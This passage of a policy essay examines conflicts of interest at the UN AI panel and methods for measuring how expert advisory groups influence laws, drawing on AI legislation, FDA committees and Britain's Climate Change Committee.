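In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times, a British news outlet, investigated the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The admission was awkward for the UN, which had presented the panel as fully independent.

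The article does not establish that money changed any finding. Four days before it appeared, the panel had published its brief on the OpenAI incident, saying that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. A donor who wanted to protect OpenAI is unlikely to have asked for that. Funders could more subtly influence which subjects a panel takes up, as critics say philanthropic money does in Washington, and a list of donors without amounts does little to rule this out.

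Bengio's many roles raise a separate issue. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of an untendered £720,000 contract for Mila, the research institute he founded, to employ researchers and writers for the Safety Report. He also joined the advisory board of a British research programme that later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, his non-profit. A minister told the House of Lords that the board had no part in choosing which projects received grants, but did not answer a question about declarations and recusals. Kahl stresses that these are questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio.

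The grants probably matter less than the concentration of influence. Bengio is in charge of one international report and jointly in charge of the other. He may well be right about AI risk, but if he is wrong, the usual check of asking another panel will work less well for governments.

### How the findings reach governments

A panel that may not recommend policy can still make one choice look more reasonable than another, for example in how it describes the evidence dilemma. The Safety Report says that acting too early and waiting too long both have drawbacks. The UN panel's executive summary mentions only the drawback of waiting, warning that by the time evidence exists, it may be too late to decide. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). As secretary-general he is free to give that advice, but he presented it as following from the science.

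The members also came close to giving advice themselves. They wrote that AI agents were a change that "demands action" and that companies needed legal incentives to develop safer systems, which most readers would call recommendations. In the UN's press release on the launch, Ressa went further than the report, saying the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high.

The clearest case of a government using either report is California's SB 53, though the influence was indirect. The Safety Report made no recommendation to California, but its evidence dilemma gave an argument for acting on incomplete evidence. California's expert working group turned that argument into advice, and state legislators then used the group's work to justify the bill.

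Direct references to a decision are harder to find. In forewords to the 2026 edition, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the report an "essential tool" for policymakers, and Vaishnaw hoped it would help shape national strategies. Neither named a law or budget that the report had changed. The UN panel presented its findings to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power to regulate. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

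## How far a group's influence can be measured

A law can contain everything an expert group recommended without the group having influenced it. Governments often appoint experts when they already plan to act, as Newsom did in California. They may also pick members who share their views, and members may leave out advice they expect ministers to reject. All of this raises the share of recommendations that become law, even if the group changes nobody's mind.

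A group's influence is the difference between what a government did and what it would have done without the group. Researchers have to estimate this difference because nobody can observe what the government would have done.

### The selection problem in numbers

Suppose 40 states are each considering a law on AI. Twenty have legislatures that are keen to pass one, each with a 75% chance of doing so, and the other 20 have reluctant legislatures, each with a 25% chance. Expert committees don't affect these chances, but 16 of the keen legislatures appoint one, compared with 4 of the reluctant ones.

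| | States with a committee that pass a law | States without a committee that pass a law |
|---|---|---|
| Keen | 12 of 16 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Reluctant | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| All | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that committees nearly double the chance of a law. The bias can also run the other way. If reluctant states had appointed 16 of the committees to put off a decision, and keen states only 4, the totals would be reversed and committees would seem to prevent laws. Comparing keen states only with other keen states removes the bias, but keenness is hard to measure.

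Counts of adopted recommendations are subject to a similar error when ministers appoint people who already agree with them. A minister who has already decided on six measures might appoint a sympathetic group, which recommends those six and four others. If the minister adopts the original six and one of the others, the group's success rate is 70%, but it has added only one measure. A more independent group might recommend ten measures the minister had never planned and see three adopted. Its success rate would be only 30%, but it would have had three times as much influence.

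### Comparing texts

To compare texts, a researcher needs the group's report, the final law and preferably every draft in between. The comparison produces a list of shared provisions, or a score for how much wording the documents share. Earlier drafts can show that an idea first came from somewhere else, as most of the main ideas in SB 53 did.

Two documents can also match because both borrowed from a third. Campaigners and companies often write model bills, templates that legislators in different states can copy. If an expert group and a senator both drew on the same template, a simple comparison of their texts would wrongly suggest that the group had influenced the senator. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes an analysis in which researchers at Brown University and the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, searched 1,804 American bills on AI and automated decisions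 for reused model-bill language.

The method can also miss influence. A group that talks officials out of a clause leaves no matching text, and a legislative drafter may turn a recommendation into legal language that no longer resembles it.

### Comparing what people wanted with what they got

Another approach measures how close the outcome came to what each participant wanted. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, calls this "preference attainment". Its main advantage is that it can detect influence nobody saw, such as private lobbying, because the effect should still show in the outcome.

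Estimates of a group's influence depend heavily on the starting point. Suppose a group wants a maximum fine of $10 million, the first draft of a bill sets it at $4 million, and the final law sets it at $6 million. The group seems to have raised the fine by $2 million. But if business lobbying would otherwise have cut the fine to $1 million, the group raised it by $5 million. If there would otherwise have been no law, the increase looks like $6 million. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers account for what would happen without a new law.

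One version of the method compares every pair of participants to see whose position was nearer the final decision. This is laborious, since the 52 members of the EU's first expert group would form 1,326 pairs on each issue. It also lowers the score of anyone with an extreme position. When researchers applied it to the negotiations over the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored substantially lower than the EU and Japan. Similarly, someone who demands a halt to AI development would score badly even if the demand made a moderate safety law easier to pass.

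Preferences are hard to establish because people may ask for more than they expect to get. An expert group's preferences are even harder to establish, since its consensus report is a compromise and may not match what any member wanted. Dür thinks preference attainment tends to overstate influence, and reconstructing a decision step by step tends to understate it.

### Reconstructing a decision

In process-tracing, researchers use drafts, minutes, press reports and interviews to reconstruct a decision, producing an account of who proposed what, who heard it and what changed afterwards. The histories of SB 53 and of the AI Act's bans use this method. A researcher studying a single case can learn enough about it to test several rival explanations, which is seldom possible with hundreds of cases.

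Records of private conversations are usually incomplete, and researchers can easily mistake missing evidence of influence for evidence that there was none. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but they are biased because lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to say that nobody influenced them. With expert groups, officials may instead want to say they were influenced, because a decision looks better if it appears to follow from science.

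Researchers may also disagree about what counts as influence. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' association that vehemently opposed a European fund to compensate for oil pollution. The fund was never set up, yet the study's author concluded that the association was not particularly influential because its effect "only touched upon technical questions". Someone could make the same argument about an expert group that changed a computing threshold, although the threshold determines which companies a law covers.

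Researchers also tend to study controversial decisions, so even a large collection of case studies may not be representative. Dür recommends combining methods, though this takes more work and does not settle which results to believe if they conflict.

### Comparing many states

Statistical comparison needs data on many places, including what laws each passed, whether it had an expert group and what else might explain the laws. It estimates how strongly groups and laws are correlated, with a margin of error. It fails when the researcher cannot measure why some places appointed groups and others did not.

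*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of this type, although it did not study expert groups. It used a database of 181 state bills on AI from 2018 to 2022. States enacted only 27 of them. The first model removed a state from the data after it passed its first AI law, while the second kept it in because it could pass more. Both models estimated how various conditions changed the odds that a state would pass an AI law in a given year.

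| Condition | Odds of a first AI law multiplied by | Odds of any AI law multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| One more percentage point of unemployment in the state | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| One more percentage point of national inflation | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Democratic control of the whole state government | 8.9 | 6.0 |

A state with a 20% chance of passing its first AI law, for example, would have about an 8% chance if unemployment were one percentage point higher. Parinandi and colleagues suggested that legislators did not want to seem enthusiastic about a technology that voters might blame for lost jobs. Legislatures may also have been busy with the pandemic in 2020, when unemployment peaked. The inflation result is harder to interpret because the rate was the same for every state and the data cover only a few years.

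The effect of Democratic control looks large but is very uncertain. It was significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval for the first model runs from 0.8 to about 100. Democratic control had no measurable effect on whether legislators introduced AI bills.

Party mattered more clearly in 3,003 votes by individual legislators. On bills to protect consumers, for instance from discriminatory algorithms, the predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans. The parties did not clearly differ on other AI bills, most of which dealt with economic growth.

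The database ended in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, so these results describe an earlier period. Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 state AI bills between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 passed. The partisan difference seems to have lasted. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, which used bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, also found that Democrats generally favoured regulation while Republicans put growth first.

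### Whether AI committees lead to consumer protection laws

*Regulating AI*, the 2026 study of state committee reports, cites Parinandi and colleagues as finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. That would be valuable evidence of influence, but the tables in their article, *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation*, do not support it, because none of the seven includes a variable for whether a state had an AI committee or task force.

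The mistake probably comes from a variable called "Member of Relevant Committee", which records whether a legislator sat on the ordinary legislative committee that handled a bill. In one model, these legislators were about four percentage points more likely to vote for a consumer protection bill. In another, which also accounted for differences between bills, the figure was about three points and no longer statistically significant. The result is about how politicians voted, not about outside experts or whether a state passed a law.

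Some of the AI laws in the period created committees. Alabama and Illinois, for example, adopted measures that required committees or programmes to promote AI. In those states a committee was part of the result the researchers were trying to explain, so they could not also treat it as the cause without separating laws that created committees from other AI laws.

A proper test would record when each state appointed its committee and compare the state's laws before and after with those of similar states that had no committee. It would also have to account for how keen legislators already were to pass laws, using the bills they had introduced before the committee existed as a rough measure.

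### Estimates from medicine and climate policy

Advisory committees on medicines provide better data on influence than AI groups do, because they vote on specific questions and regulators then make a clear decision. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted in line with 88% of the votes they could compare with its decisions, both overall and for new drugs.

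| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved it by November 2022 | FDA had not approved it |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 142 | 5 |
| Against | 20 | 40 |

Some of that agreement would have occurred anyway, because most votes were positive and the FDA approved most drugs. If the FDA had approved the same number of drugs regardless of the votes, about 62% of its decisions would still have matched them. The votes against approval are more informative, since the FDA eventually approved a third of those drugs. It often did so years later, when new evidence may have been available, and usually without asking the committee again.

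The remaining agreement does not prove influence. Daval and colleagues suggest that the committees may have persuaded the FDA, predicted its decisions, or been chosen by officials who wanted a particular answer. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* helps check the last possibility. Half of the voters in 88 meetings were temporary members, whom officials could have used to tip a vote. Their recommendations matched the FDA's actions 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that officials stacked the committees, but they could also have favoured like-minded people when they chose the permanent members.

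The FDA also convened these committees less often, with 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Even a high rate of agreement is based only on the questions that an agency asks.

Britain's Climate Change Committee is closer to most AI groups because it recommends policies across many departments. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined the government's written replies to 592 of the committee's recommendations between 2009 and 2020. The government accepted 23%. According to CAST's briefing on the same research, *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), it accepted only 2% of those in full. It rejected nearly half of the recommendations and gave noncommittal replies to most of the rest.

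The government was nearly five times as likely to accept repeated recommendations on adapting to climate change as new ones. Repetition may have persuaded ministers, or the committee may have repeated the advice it thought they were close to accepting. If repetition helps, temporary groups such as California's are at a disadvantage.

As with Kennedy and pesticides, written acceptance does not guarantee action. Ministers can also reject advice and later do something similar. Averchenkova et al. (2018), in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, credited the same committee with influencing new laws on energy, infrastructure, housing and water, but thought the government had overlooked important advice. Dudley (2024) supplemented the statistics with interviews of 36 senior figures to find out when officials had used the recommendations.

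For a broad report on AI policy, the climate committee's 23% is a more realistic starting point than the FDA's 88%. A government can approve one drug without changing anything else, but a long list of policy recommendations needs money, staff and often legislation. Neither figure measures how many decisions would have been different without the experts.

### Public comments as a rival channel

Experts can also advise a government without being appointed. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and anyone may reply. An idea in an expert group's report may therefore have also reached officials through dozens of other submissions, which makes it harder to credit the group.

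*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The study used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

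This is evidence against the common fear that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical research. But Tran and colleagues removed reports that people had attached to their comments, so a company that attached its own study without citing it would seem to have offered less evidence than it did. Companies can also influence officials without citing anything, such as by telephoning the president.

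Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all commenters' citations to their own material. These 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

Tran and colleagues interpret civil society groups as honest brokers, in Pielke's sense, because the groups cited many kinds of source. That interpretation is doubtful because a campaigner can cite court cases, government statistics and research articles that all support the same conclusion, and the data do not show which policies each commenter favoured.

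The study also cannot show whether any of this evidence changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not yet led to one. Tran and colleagues cite work by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. Legislators who quote an expert report may have a similar motive.

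The same caution applies to accusations of regulatory capture. Tran and colleagues cite Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule can match what one group wanted even if that group did not capture the regulator. Someone who doubts that SB 53 proves the influence of California's experts should also doubt that a weakened bill alone proves the influence of industry.

### Better records

Governments could make influence easier to trace. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) recommends naming the statute, rule, budget line or contract clause that will enforce each recommendation. North Carolina's AI roadmap already gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a date, so outsiders can check whether anyone acted on them. To find out whether the recommendations changed what the government did, outsiders would also need to know what officials had planned beforehand. A government could briefly state its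 plans on the day it appoints a group, although ministers may prefer not to commit themselves so early.
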